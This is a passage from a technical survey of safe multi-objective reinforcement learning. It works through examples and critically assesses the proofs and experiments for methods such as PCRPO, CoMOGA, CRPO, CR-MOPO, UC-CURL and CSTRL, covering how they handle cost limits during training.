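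*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents the third approach, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO). The method sets a band around the limit c, from c + h⁻ to c + h⁺, where h⁻ is negative and h⁺ is positive. It uses only the cost gradient when the cost is above the band, only the reward gradient when the cost is below it, and a combination of the two when the cost is inside it.

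If the gradients do not conflict, PCRPO averages them. If they do, it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Let g_r be the reward gradient and g_s the direction that reduces the cost fastest. The projected gradients are

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_s/‖g_s‖²) g_s,

g_s⁺ = g_s − (g_s·g_r/‖g_r‖²) g_r.

In the example, g_r⁺ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which leaves the cost unchanged, and g_s⁺ = (−1, 1) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1), which leaves the reward unchanged. Their average, (1, 1.5), improves both. With a small enough step, the average improves both whenever the gradients conflict but aren't exactly opposite.

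When the reward and safety gradients are exactly opposite, both projections are zero. This happens in the original running example if the log-odds of "fast" are the only parameter. Suppose the band runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and the agent starts at p = 0.5, with the step sizes of the earlier worked run. Four cost-only steps lower the expected cost to 3.10, which is inside the band but slightly over the limit, and the policy stops changing. PCRPO lets a violation continue inside the band if no step improves both reward and safety. The designer can shrink h⁺ and h⁻ towards zero during training, so that the policy eventually falls outside the band and ordinary switching resumes.

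### Evidence for PCRPO

The theory behind PCRPO is weaker than CRPO's. Gu and colleagues claim that each combined step improves performance and that the steps converge to the optimum. The function in their proof has gradient g_r + g_s, so it is the total reward minus the total cost and does not include the limit. In the running example, that function is 2 + 8p − 10p = 2 − 2p, which is highest at "always slow", not at the best feasible policy. Steady improvement also does not guarantee a global optimum when the function isn't concave.

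They also argue that projection is better than plain averaging because it gives a longer combined gradient. It does in the example above, where the length is 1.8 with projection and 1.6 with averaging, but not in general. For gradients of (4, 0) and (−1, 0.2), projection gives a length of about 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the plain average. The better argument for projection is that it makes neither reward nor safety worse.

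The experiments are more encouraging. Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on two simulated robots from Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark they built. One robot walks and earns reward for forward speed, with a cost for energy use. The other is a humanoid that earns reward for standing up, with a cost that combines its actions and the forces on its body. PCRPO had better reward and cost on both tasks. However, training ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so the results do not show how safe the robots would be from the start.

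They also tested PCRPO on tasks from the Omnisafe benchmark, in which a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold. The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods, PCPO and CUP. On Hopper, PCRPO met the cost limit and earned the most reward. On Ant, PCRPO and PCPO met the limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it. PCRPO's reward on Ant was comparable to those of the other methods, though PCPO earned less.

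On the walking task, Gu and colleagues also tried four settings of the band, including fixed bounds 20 above and below the limit and bounds that shrank over time. All four balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. When both bounds shrank, the cost settled at the limit and the reward stayed high. On the humanoid task, they replaced their projection with gradient surgery, an earlier method by Yu and colleagues, and both reward and safety got worse. The variant of gradient surgery they analyse projects only one gradient, so the combined step can still conflict with safety.

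These results suggest that softer switching helps with neural networks and that the form of projection matters, but they come from a small number of tasks. The comparison with CRPO also uses the team's own benchmark.

### LP3: learning the weights

*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki et al., 2022) also treats rewards and costs as separate objectives, but its framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), learns how much weight, or preference, to give each. LP3 alternates between improving the policy for the current preferences and adjusting the preferences so that the policy meets the constraints. Different implementations of these two steps can reproduce existing methods, including the Lagrange multiplier, or lead to new ones.

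A preference over reward and cost contains the same information as a multiplier. In the running example, the balancing multiplier of 0.8 corresponds to a weight of 5/9 on reward and 4/9 on cost. While the policy is over the limit, the weight on cost grows, but the weight on reward stays above zero. LP3 therefore lets the agent pursue reward during a violation, which CR-MOPO does not.

The form of LP3 that Gu and colleagues compare with CR-MOPO builds on MO-MPO, an optimiser that expresses preferences by limiting how far each objective may change the action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Doubling a reward therefore does not double its influence, although it would in a weighted sum of gradients. In the two-gradient example, doubling a reward brought the conflict back for CR-MOPO.

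Gu and colleagues object that LP3 depends heavily on accurate action values, does not analyse conflicts between gradients and has no convergence guarantee. Kim and colleagues add that updating policy and preferences together can destabilise training, since a mistake in one affects the other. Both groups propose competing methods, but the concern about instability fits the behaviour of plain multipliers described earlier. Unlike CR-MOPO, LP3 includes an algorithm that learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, which is useful if the designer does not yet know the exact limit.

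### CoMOGA: turning objectives into constraints

Kim and colleagues take the opposite approach to methods that turn constraints into objectives. Their Constrained Multi-Objective Gradient Aggregator (CoMOGA) turns every objective into a constraint on the next step. It looks for the smallest step d that improves each reward by a required amount and keeps each cost within its limit:

minimise dᵀHd subject to gᵢ·d ≥ ωᵢeᵢ for every reward i, and Jₖ + bₖ·d ≤ cₖ for every cost k.

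Here H is a matrix used to measure the size of the step (such as the Fisher information matrix), ωᵢ is the preference for reward i, and bₖ is the gradient of cost k. Under the linear approximation, eᵢ is the largest improvement in reward i that a step of the maximum size could achieve. If the solution exceeds this size, CoMOGA shortens it without changing its direction.

The gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) can serve as an example again, with equal preferences of 0.5 and a step whose ordinary length is at most 1. The largest possible improvements are 4 for distance and 1.41 for photographs, so the step must achieve at least half of each, or 2 and 0.71. The smallest step that does so is (0.5, 1.21). Its length is about 1.31, so CoMOGA shortens it to (0.38, 0.92), which improves the rewards by about 1.53 and 0.54, or 38% of the largest possible improvement in each. Doubling a reward would double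 both its gradient and its required improvement, leaving the step unchanged. The step's inner product with every reward gradient is also never negative, which CR-MOPO guarantees only for suitable values of ψ₂.

Unlike CR-MOPO, CoMOGA accounts for the costs while the policy is still safe. The reward steps in the worked run change the log-odds by 0.16. In the original running example, a change of that size raises the cost by about 0.34 near p = 0.3. If the cost is already closer to the limit than that, no step satisfies both conditions, and Kim and colleagues set the update to zero. The policy would then stop just below the limit, whereas CRPO would step over it. With a smaller maximum step, CoMOGA would get closer to the best feasible policy. Violations are still possible because the cost condition relies on a linear approximation and estimated costs.

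If the policy violates a limit, CoMOGA drops the reward conditions and looks for the smallest step that satisfies all the cost conditions. Kim and colleagues cite CRPO as one of the inspirations for this recovery step. Like rectification, the recovery step overrides reward, but it handles all the constraints together. In the earlier example with a "rough" action, reducing one cost raised the other. A recovery step would require both costs to fall to their limits, though this might take several shortened steps.

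CoMOGA also trains one network for many preferences by giving it the preference as an input, along with the state. For each sampled preference, the algorithm calculates the updated policy, then trains the network to match all of these policies as closely as possible. A user can then choose a different balance between distance and photographs without retraining, whereas CR-MOPO would need a new run with different weights.

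For finite states and actions, Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version converges to a safe Pareto optimal policy if a strictly safe policy exists. Its reward steps also include the costs, with a weight that shrinks to zero along with the step size, and its recovery steps contain no reward term. As training continues, it therefore approaches the original switching rule, which takes reward steps when the policy is within the limits and cost steps otherwise.

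## What is proved in the tabular setting

Xu and colleagues prove that, in the tabular setting, the policy CRPO returns gets nearly as much reward as the best feasible policy and, on average, exceeds each limit only slightly. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates. Gu and colleagues extend the argument to several rewards and prove the same rate for CR-MOPO, although some poor policies also satisfy their theorem's measure of reward.

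### The two theorems

Both theorems assume a softmax policy with one parameter for each state-action pair, bounded rewards and costs at each step, and at least one policy that meets every limit. Learning can start from any parameters. The designer has to fix T in advance because the step size, the tolerance and the effort per evaluation depend on it.

For temporal-difference learning, the theorems also assume that the agent samples each state-action pair as often as the current policy visits it in the long run, and that this frequency is positive for every pair. The learning rate at the k-th temporal-difference update must shrink like 1/k^σ, for some σ between 0 and 1.

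CR-MOPO needs one more assumption. In every reward step, the final weight on each reward must lie between 0 and a constant B₁, and the weights must add up to at least a positive constant B₂.

The table gives the settings and the guarantees, where n is the number of state-action pairs and m is the number of rewards. "Order" leaves out constant factors.

| | CRPO | CR-MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α | (1−γ)^1.5 / √(nT) | order (1−γ)² / (mB₁√(nT)) |
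| Tolerance β | order √n / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T) | order mB₁√n / ((1−γ)² √T) |
| Reward of the output | below the best feasible total by at most the order of β | smallest weighted gap at most β/B₂ |
| Cost of the output | above each limit by at most the order of β | above each limit by at most β |

The "smallest weighted gap" between a safe Pareto optimal policy π* and the output is the minimum of Σ uᵢ (Rᵢ(π*) − Rᵢ(output)) over all non-negative weights uᵢ that add up to one.

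The bounds apply to the output's reward and cost, averaged over the random draw from the accepted set. With temporal-difference learning, the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, because there is a small chance δ that some estimate during the run is badly wrong.

Neither theorem requires that a strictly safe policy exist. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues requires one. Rectification doesn't, because the tolerance provides the margin that a strictly safe policy would otherwise provide.

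### How each update changes the distance to a feasible policy

Let D be the Kullback–Leibler distance, described earlier, between the current policy π and a feasible comparison policy π*, normally the best one. In each state s, the distance is Σₐ π*(a|s) ln(π*(a|s)/π(a|s)). D averages this over states, weighted by how often π* visits each one.

Suppose first that the action values are exact, and let Z(s) be the number by which a reward step divides the probabilities in state s to make them add up to one again. The step reduces D by the average over states of

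(α/(1−γ)) Σ π*(a|s) Q₀(s, a) − ln Z(s).

For small steps, ln Z(s) is close to α/(1−γ) times the average of Q₀ under the current policy. The fall in D is then close to α/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the actions that π* would choose. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, connects this to the total reward: the same average advantage, divided by 1−γ, equals J₀(π*) − J₀(πₜ). For a reward step, this gives

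D(πₜ) − D(πₜ₊₁) ≥ α (J₀(π*) − J₀(πₜ)) − α²G,

and for a rectification step on cost i,

D(πₜ) − D(πₜ₊₁) ≥ α (Jᵢ(πₜ) − Jᵢ(π*)) − α²G.

The term α²G accounts for overshooting, which is the error in approximating ln Z(s). G is a constant that depends on the problem.

The worked run with α = 0.02 shows both cases. At the start, p = 0.5 and D is 0.082. The policy's cost is 2 higher than that of the best feasible policy, so the first rectification step should reduce D by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, minus the overshoot. D actually falls by 0.035, to 0.047, so the overshoot is 0.005. At iteration 4, the accepted policy has a total reward of 4.48, which is more than the best feasible total of 4.4. The next reward step therefore increases D, by about 0.004.

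### Why the accepted set is good enough

Adding these inequalities over all T updates cancels every intermediate distance. Only D(π₀) and D(π_T) remain, and the proof can drop D(π_T) because it is not negative. The result is

α Σ (J₀(π*) − J₀(πₜ)) + α Σ (Jᵢ(πₜ) − Jᵢ(π*)) ≤ D(π₀) + α²GT,

where the first sum runs over accepted policies and the second over rejected ones, each with the cost the algorithm chose to reduce. A rejected policy has a cost above cᵢ + β, while π* costs at most cᵢ, so every term in the second sum is greater than β. If the algorithm rejects R policies,

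α Σ (J₀(π*) − J₀(πₜ)) + αβR ≤ D(π₀) + α²GT.

Now suppose the designer makes β large enough that the right side is less than αβT/2. Three things follow.

- The accepted set is not empty. If the algorithm rejected every policy, the left side would be αβT, which is more than the right side.
- If the algorithm accepts fewer than half of the policies, then αβR alone exceeds the right side. The remaining sum must be negative, so the accepted policies earn more than π* on average.
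- If it accepts at least half and they earn less than π* on average, the total shortfall is at most βT/2. Spread over at least T/2 policies, this is at most β each.

A policy drawn at random from the accepted set has an expected reward at most β below that of π*. Its expected cost exceeds each limit by at most β because the algorithm checked every accepted policy.

The algorithm can accept fewer than half of its policies in a simple problem. Suppose "fast" had a cost of 0.2 and the limit on total cost were 0.6, so that p = 0.3 is still the best feasible policy. A reward step would then raise the log-odds four times as much as a rectification step lowers them, so in the long run the algorithm would reject four policies for each one it accepts. With a suitable β, the accepted policies would still pass the theorem's test, because they would go slightly over the limit and so earn at least as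 much as the best feasible policy.

With estimated action values, each inequality gains an error term. Xu and colleagues require every estimated table of values to be within √((1−γ)n/T) of the true one in Euclidean distance, so the errors shrink at the same rate as the rest of the bound.

### Why the errors shrink like 1/√T

The condition on the tolerance is β > 2(D(π₀)/(αT) + αG). The first term grows as α shrinks, because the policy needs more updates to cover the initial distance, and the second grows with α, because each update overshoots more. The bound is smallest at α = √(D(π₀)/(GT)), where it equals 4√(D(π₀)G/T).

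In the running example, G can be 12.5, and D(π₀) is 0.082 when the initial policy has p = 0.5. For 10,000 updates, the formulas give a step size of about 0.0008 and a tolerance of about 0.04. The output policy then has a cost of at most about 3.04 and a reward of at least about 4.36, compared with 3 and 4.4 for the best feasible policy.

Without constraints, the natural policy gradient converges faster. Agarwal and colleagues prove an error proportional to 1/T by showing that the overshoot in each update is at most a fixed multiple of the improvement in reward. With a single objective, these improvements add up to at most the largest possible total reward, so the total overshoot stays bounded however long learning lasts.

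This argument fails when the algorithm switches between reward and rectification steps. In the worked run, one reward step raises the expected reward from 4.48 to 4.76, and the next rectification step lowers it to 4.41. The agent keeps regaining reward it has lost, so the sum of its improvements has no limit. Xu and colleagues instead bound each improvement by how far the update moves the parameters. The number of state-action pairs enters the theorem through this bound, because a table with more entries can move further in total.

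### How many updates the formula requires

The appendix of Gu and colleagues gives an explicit tolerance for temporal-difference learning:

β = 4mB₁√n (r_max√D(π₀) + 2) / ((1−γ)²√T),

where r_max is the largest reward or cost in one step. Consider a modest problem with 100 states, 5 actions, two rewards, a discount of 0.99, and B₁ = r_max = 1. If the agent starts by choosing all actions equally often, D(π₀) is at most ln 5, or about 1.61. The formula then gives

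β = 4 × 2 × 22.36 × (1.27 + 2) / (0.0001 × √T) ≈ 5,850,000/√T.

No policy in this problem can have an expected total cost above 1/(1−γ) = 100.

| Updates T | Tolerance β |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,850 |
| 3.4 billion | 100 |
| 340 billion | 10 |
| 34 trillion | 1 |

With up to about 3.4 billion updates, the tolerance is at least as large as the highest possible cost, so every policy would pass the check, the algorithm would never rectify, and the bound on cost would hold for any policy. Reaching a tolerance of 1, or 1% of the highest possible cost, takes about 34 trillion updates. The steps of the published proof lead to a factor of 6, not 4, in front of r_max√D(π₀), which raises these counts by at least 40%.

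CRPO's formula for the same problem, with one reward, gives a tolerance of about 385,000/√T, which falls below 100 after 15 million updates and reaches 1 after about 150 billion. This comparison is probably too favorable to CRPO, because CRPO's proof appears to omit a factor of 1/(1−γ). The update changes the parameters by α/(1−γ) times the action values, but the step that bounds the effect of this change uses only α. Restoring the factor makes the exponent of 1−γ equal to 2, as in CR-MOPO. At a discount of 0.99, this multiplies the tolerance by up to 10 and the number of updates needed by up to 100.

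Most of these very large numbers come from loose bounds, not the method. In the running example with 10,000 updates, CRPO's formula sets the tolerance at 6.3, while the calculation above gives 0.04. With the published settings, the agent would not rectify until its cost passed 9.3. It would reach that level after about 1,500 reward steps and stay near it, so most of the accepted policies would have a cost about three times the limit. The theorem would still hold because it allows an excess of that size.

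A sharper bound on the overshoot does not depend on the number of states and actions. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, gives G = 1/(8(1−γ)⁴) when rewards and costs are at most 1. Neither paper makes this calculation. If the action values are exact and the two weights sum to at most 2, the tolerance in the 100-state problem falls below 100 after about 130,000 updates and reaches 1 after about 1.3 billion. The published formula requires about 26,000 times as many updates, but even the reduced number is far more than a designer could run on a physical robot.

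### The cost of evaluating each policy

The counts so far cover only policy updates, but the evaluation before each update also has to be more accurate when T is larger. When σ is close to 1, the number of temporal-difference updates in each evaluation grows roughly in proportion to T. Xu and colleagues conclude that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² policy updates, each with about that many temporal-difference updates. The total therefore grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much experience.

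CR-MOPO needs about T/((1−γ)²n) temporal-difference updates per evaluation, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the 100-state problem, this is 20T. Reaching a tolerance of 100 then takes about 2 × 10²⁰ updates in total, and reaching a tolerance of 1 takes about 2 × 10²⁸.

The constants left out here may matter more than the powers of T. The estimates must be accurate for every state-action pair, including pairs the policy rarely visits. Suppose the running example had a third action, "stall", with no reward and a cost of 1. Every reward step and every rectification step would make "stall" less likely relative to "slow". With a million updates and CRPO's step size, the agent would eventually choose "stall" less than once in 10¹⁵ steps. Each evaluation would use tens of millions of samples, so it would almost certainly contain no example of "stall", and the table entry for that action could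 not improve.

The theorems assume that every state-action pair has a positive probability, but a softmax policy can make that probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no single positive lower bound holds for every policy the agent might reach. This may do little harm in practice, because an action that is wrongly overvalued becomes more likely again, and the agent then samples it. However, the stated number of temporal-difference updates has a hidden factor that can become very large.

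### The version with Monte Carlo estimates

Gu and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates each action value from a single run of random length. The run starts with that action and continues after each step with probability √γ. The agent adds up the rewards, multiplying the reward h steps after the start by γ^(h/2). The run reaches that step with probability γ^(h/2), so the reward's average weight is γ^h, the correct discount. The estimate is therefore unbiased, though noisy. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 200 steps on average, however large T is.

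The proof uses the fact that the errors in the cost estimates average to zero. This is true over all policies but not over the accepted ones, because the algorithm uses the same noisy estimates to decide which policies to accept. Suppose the policy p = 0.5, with a true cost of 5, gets an estimate of 2 half the time and 8 the other half. The estimates are right on average. But with a limit of 3 and a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm accepts this policy half the time, always when the estimate is 3 too low. The policy's true cost exceeds the limit by 2, which is ten times the tolerance.

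The published argument therefore does not establish the cost bound for this version. Averaging enough runs to make each check reliable could repair the argument, but the number of runs would have to grow as the tolerance shrinks.

This version also needs the momentum in the reward weights described earlier. At the τ-th reward step, the newest weights can have a share of at most (1−γ)/(mτ√n) under the theorem. In the 100-state problem, this is about 0.02% at the first step. Even over 34 trillion reward steps, the shares add up to less than 1%, so the weights would hardly move from their starting values. The calculation in the appendix needs only a milder condition, in which the share falls as 1/√τ. The shares then add up to 1 after about 2.5 million steps, which is still very slow for a method meant to respond to conflicts between gradients as they arise.

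### Which policy the guarantee covers

Both theorems apply to a policy drawn at random from the accepted set, not to the last policy, which a designer would normally keep. The worked run ends in a repeating cycle, so its last policy might have a cost of 2.85 or might be a rejected one with a cost of 3.54.

The stronger property, last-iterate convergence, means that the current policy itself approaches the best feasible one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* proves it for a primal-dual method with any number of constraints, provided the action values are exact. The method regularises the objective by adding terms that discourage extreme policies and multipliers. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* lists other primal-dual methods with this property, including two that require a strictly safe policy and allow only one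 constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) continues this work for several constraints. These proofs all depend on the multiplier, so they do not apply to a method without one.

However, rectification controls cost more tightly than the theorems show. They bound the average cost of the accepted policies, but the algorithm checks each policy separately. If the estimates are as accurate as the temporal-difference version requires, no accepted policy exceeds any limit by more than about β. An acceptable average therefore cannot come from combining very unsafe policies with very cautious ones, as it can in the signed sums described earlier.

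The reward guarantee holds only on average, so the draw may still pick a low-reward policy left over from a cautious start. A designer can avoid this by returning the accepted policy with the highest estimated reward, as Polyak's method does. The guarantee still holds, apart from estimation error, because the highest reward is at least the average and every accepted policy meets the cost bound. However, the returned policy will often be among those furthest over the limit.

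Neither theorem limits the costs of the rejected policies. A bound on those needs further assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

### What the smallest gap leaves open

Gu and colleagues conclude that CR-MOPO is guaranteed to find a safe Pareto optimal policy under mild conditions, but the reward bound in their theorem does not support this. The weighted gap is linear in the weights, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the reward with the smallest gap. The theorem therefore requires the output to come close to π* on only one reward.

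This can mean little, as the survey robot from the previous section shows. Suppose π* chooses "fast" 30% of the time, "slow" 35% and "stop" 35%.

| Policy | Distance | Photographs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 100% stop | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 30% fast, 70% stop | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3 |

A robot that always stops earns 3.7 less distance reward than π* but 0.4 more photograph reward. Its smallest gap is −0.4, so it is better than optimal by the theorem's measure, even though the safe policy in the last row earns more of both rewards.

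The proof supports a somewhat stronger conclusion than the theorem states. The argument doesn't require π* to be the best policy, so the bound holds against each feasible policy. No fixed feasible policy can therefore beat the output by more than the bound on every reward, when the smallest gap is averaged over the draw. This is close to an approximate form of weak Pareto optimality, which rules out only policies that another policy beats on every reward. For example, the robot that always stops has gaps of 3.0 and 0.3 compared with the policy in the last row, so its smallest gap is 0.3. If the bound is below 0.3, the algorithm can't return the always-stop policy every time.

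Even under this reading, the theorem gives no guarantee for the balance the designer asked for. If the designer weights distance and photographs equally, the robot that always stops has a total of 4.0, compared with 7.3 for the best safe policies. CRPO has a guarantee for the equally weighted sum when that sum is its single reward. CR-MOPO has no such guarantee because its weights change from step to step, and the proof controls only the gap under the weights used at each step.

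The proof also divides by B₂ where it should divide by the sum of the weights, which is at least B₂, to turn a weighted gap into an average. Dividing by B₂ gives a valid upper bound when the gap is positive, but when the gap is negative it can give a value that is too low, which makes the result look better than it is. Suppose B₂ is 1 and the accepted set has two policies, one with a weighted gap of +1 and weights that sum to 1, the other with a weighted gap of −1 and weights that sum to 2. The correct average is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, but the proof's bound is 0. The problem disappears if the weights have the same sum in every step.

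### Whether the proof analyses the published algorithm

The proof for CR-MOPO uses the tabular reward step described in the previous section, in which each weight λᵢ is a number. The algorithm that Gu and colleagues write out differs from this, on a close reading of their formulas.

Their formula for the weights is

λᵢ = ξᵢ(θᵢ + ψ₂)(ψ₁F + ψ₂I)⁻¹,

where θᵢ is the weight from the dual problem (written wᵢ earlier) and F is the Fisher information matrix. The last factor is a matrix, so λᵢ is a matrix too. The theorem, however, assumes that each λᵢ lies between 0 and B₁ and that their sum is at least B₂, which makes sense only for numbers.

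The direction of the step also differs. The algorithm multiplies the weighted gradients by the inverse of ψ₁F + ψ₂I, while the proof multiplies them by the pseudoinverse of F alone. The two agree up to a constant factor only if ψ₂ is zero, but the method requires ψ₂ to be positive.

The difference matters for actions the policy rarely takes. In the original running example, let the log-odds of "fast" be the only parameter, with ψ₁ = 1 and a preference weight of 1.

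| Probability of "fast" | Step with ψ₂ = 0 | Step with ψ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 2.78 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.16 |

The natural policy gradient moves the log-odds equally fast from p = 0.01 and p = 0.3, but with ψ₂ = 1 the step from p = 0.01 is about 18 times smaller, so the algorithm regains some of the ordinary gradient's weakness. The proof cannot cover this case because it requires every reward step to multiply the action probabilities by exp(αΣλᵢQᵢ/(1−γ)). Otherwise, the distance to π* does not change by the amount used in the proof.

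A small change to the algorithm would make it match the proof. The designer could use ξᵢ(θᵢ + ψ₂) as the weights, without the matrix, and then take an ordinary natural policy gradient step. The assumption about the weights would then hold automatically. With two rewards, equal preferences of 0.5 and ψ₂ = 0.5, each weight is at most 0.75 and their sum is always 1, which also removes the problem with dividing by B₂. But the step would no longer solve the max-min problem exactly, so it might avoid fewer conflicts.

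The algorithm and the proof both use the natural policy gradient for rectification steps, so the argument that each of these steps moves the policy towards a feasible one applies to CR-MOPO as published. The bounds on its output do not follow, because they also depend on the reward steps between rectifications.

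## What it takes to avoid violations during learning

Rectification cannot prevent violations, even when learning starts from a safe policy, because it corrects a policy only after the agent has run it and exceeded the limit.

If the cost estimates were exact, lowering the threshold for rectification would prevent violations. With the step size in the worked run of CRPO, a reward step from a policy with a cost of 2.65 raises the cost to 2.97. An agent that starts below the limit of 3 and rectifies at any cost above 2.65 would therefore never exceed the limit. An agent that still has to learn how its environment works doesn't know how far to lower the threshold. It can instead plan pessimistically, assuming the highest costs consistent with its data, and fall back on a policy the designer already knows is safe.

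### Tightening the limit

In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021) tighten the limit at first and relax it as the agent learns. Their algorithm, UC-CURL, measures rewards and costs by their long-run averages per step. The agent knows the reward and cost of every action in every state, but not the transition probabilities.

UC-CURL starts a new epoch whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. It then works out which transition probabilities are compatible with the data and finds the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable of them. The policy must meet a limit that is lower than the true one by

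ε = K√(ln t / t),

where t is the number of steps so far and K is a constant. In the running example, the limit is 0.3 per step. With K = √2, the agent aims for an average cost of about 0.18 after 1,000 steps, 0.26 after 10,000 and 0.295 after a million.

After T steps, with high probability, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, so the total excess stays below a constant. The average reward falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√T. Agarwal and colleagues call the bound on cost zero violation, but they note that the agent can still break the constraints early. Their measure also averages the cost over all steps before comparing it with the limit, so low costs later can offset an early violation, as in the signed sums described earlier.

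UC-CURL requires that some safe policy keep the cost below its limit by a large enough margin, though the algorithm can run without being given that policy. For a single cost with a plain limit, the margin must exceed S·T_M·√A, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and T_M is the longest expected time to get from one state to another. No problem where the limit matters can meet this requirement, because an average cost between 0 and 1 leaves a margin of at most 1. A second version multiplies the required margin by √((ln T)/T), where T is a number of steps that the agent is sure to take. About 100 steps are then enough in the running example, but a problem with 100 states, 5 actions, a T_M of 100 and a margin of 0.3 requires about 140 billion steps.

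The experiments used the queue from Altman's work, with 100 runs of 100,000 steps. Larger values of K removed the violations but also lowered the reward. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the value of K in their theorem may be hard to calculate in practice. A designer would then have to find a suitable value by trial, which can itself cause violations.

### Why the agent needs a safe policy to start with

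When the agent knows nothing about the costs, any policy it tries might exceed the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, in problems with a single state and without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within the constraints throughout learning and bring its average loss of reward down to zero.

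The usual remedy is to assume that the designer knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. This is often realistic. Stradi and colleagues mention "do-nothing" policies, and a cautious rule-based controller could play the same role in a self-driving car. Because the safe policy's expected cost is below the limit, the agent can occasionally try an unfamiliar action and keep its expected cost within the limit, even if it assumes the worst about that action's cost.

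*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this margin in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The algorithm adds an allowance for error to every reward and cost estimate, so unfamiliar actions look both more rewarding and more dangerous. Suppose the cost limit is 3 and the safe policy has a cost of 1. The agent runs the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below 2, halfway between 1 and 3. From then on, it considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is at most 3 and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. With high probability, every policy it runs is within the limit.

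### How CSTRL chooses a policy

OptPess-LP handles a single reward. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several rewards with an algorithm called Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning (CSTRL). CSTRL applies to problems with finite sets of states and actions and episodes of a fixed H steps. The agent doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities in advance.

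CSTRL describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability of each combination of state, action and next state at each step. Expected totals are linear in these probabilities, as they are in the visit frequencies in the proof for ReLOAD. The agent can therefore search among the safe policies with standard convex optimisation.

Let c be the limit on a cost and b the known expected cost of the safe policy. Each episode after the first proceeds as follows.

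1. The agent estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its data, with an allowance for error that shrinks with the number of visits.
2. It multiplies each entry of the current occupancy measure by an exponential of the optimistic reward, much as a natural policy gradient step does with action probabilities.
3. It projects the result onto the nearest occupancy measure that is compatible with the data and meets the limits under optimistic cost estimates. This gives a candidate policy.
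4. It calculates the candidate's pessimistic cost U, using the highest costs and the least favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, up to a maximum of H.
5. If U is above c, it runs the safe policy with probability ψ = (U − c)/(U − b) and the candidate otherwise. If U is at most c, it runs the candidate.

With several constraints, the agent uses the largest ψ. If the projection in part 3 has no solution, it runs the safe policy.

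The projection uses optimistic costs so that it does not exclude the best safe policy just because the agent has little data about it. The candidate may therefore be unsafe, so the random choice in part 5 has to compensate. If the candidate's true cost is at most U, the expected cost over this choice is at most (1 − ψ)U + ψb, which equals c.

### The first episode

The running example has the same expected totals in an undiscounted episode of 10 steps, and the limit is still 3. Suppose the designer knows that p = 0.1 is safe and has an expected total cost of 1.

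CSTRL's first candidate is the uniform policy, which chooses every action equally often. The agent has no data, so it assumes that this policy could incur a cost of 1 at every step, or 10 in total. It therefore runs the safe policy with probability (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9 and the uniform policy with probability 2/9. The expected cost is at most

(2/9) × 10 + (7/9) × 1 = 3.

The uniform policy actually costs 5, so the true expectation is lower.

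| First episode | Probability | Expected cost | Chance of a cost above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy, p = 0.1 | 78% | 1 | 1% |
| Uniform policy, p = 0.5 | 22% | 5 | 83% |
| Before the draw | – | 1.89 | 19% |

The agent randomly chooses the safe or the uniform policy at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. In 22% of cases, it spends the first episode on the uniform policy, whose expected cost is well over the limit. Li and colleagues count this as zero violation because their proof treats the random choice as part of the policy, so the safe policy's low cost offsets the uniform policy's high cost before they compare the total with the limit.

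CSTRL also makes several draws per episode. Besides the main policy, it runs an auxiliary policy for each reward to learn how much of that reward any safe policy can achieve. With two rewards there are three runs, and if the draws are independent, the chance that at least one uses the uniform policy is about 53%.

### Later episodes

The same offsetting can continue for a long time. Suppose the agent's cost estimates are exact, but it still allows for an error of ξ at each step. The optimistic check then accepts candidates with a true cost of up to 3 + 10ξ, and a candidate at that limit has a pessimistic cost of 3 + 20ξ.

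| Allowance ξ | True cost of boldest candidate | Pessimistic cost | Probability of safe policy | Expected cost before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 67% | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 4 | 33% | 2.67 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 9% | 2.91 |

At an allowance of 0.05, in two out of three episodes the agent runs a policy with an expected cost of 3.5. For a plan of a million episodes and a 5% chance of failure, CSTRL's formula requires about 4,200 visits to an action at a given step before the allowance is that small. The excess shrinks as data accumulate, and the expected cost averaged over the draw stays below 3 throughout.

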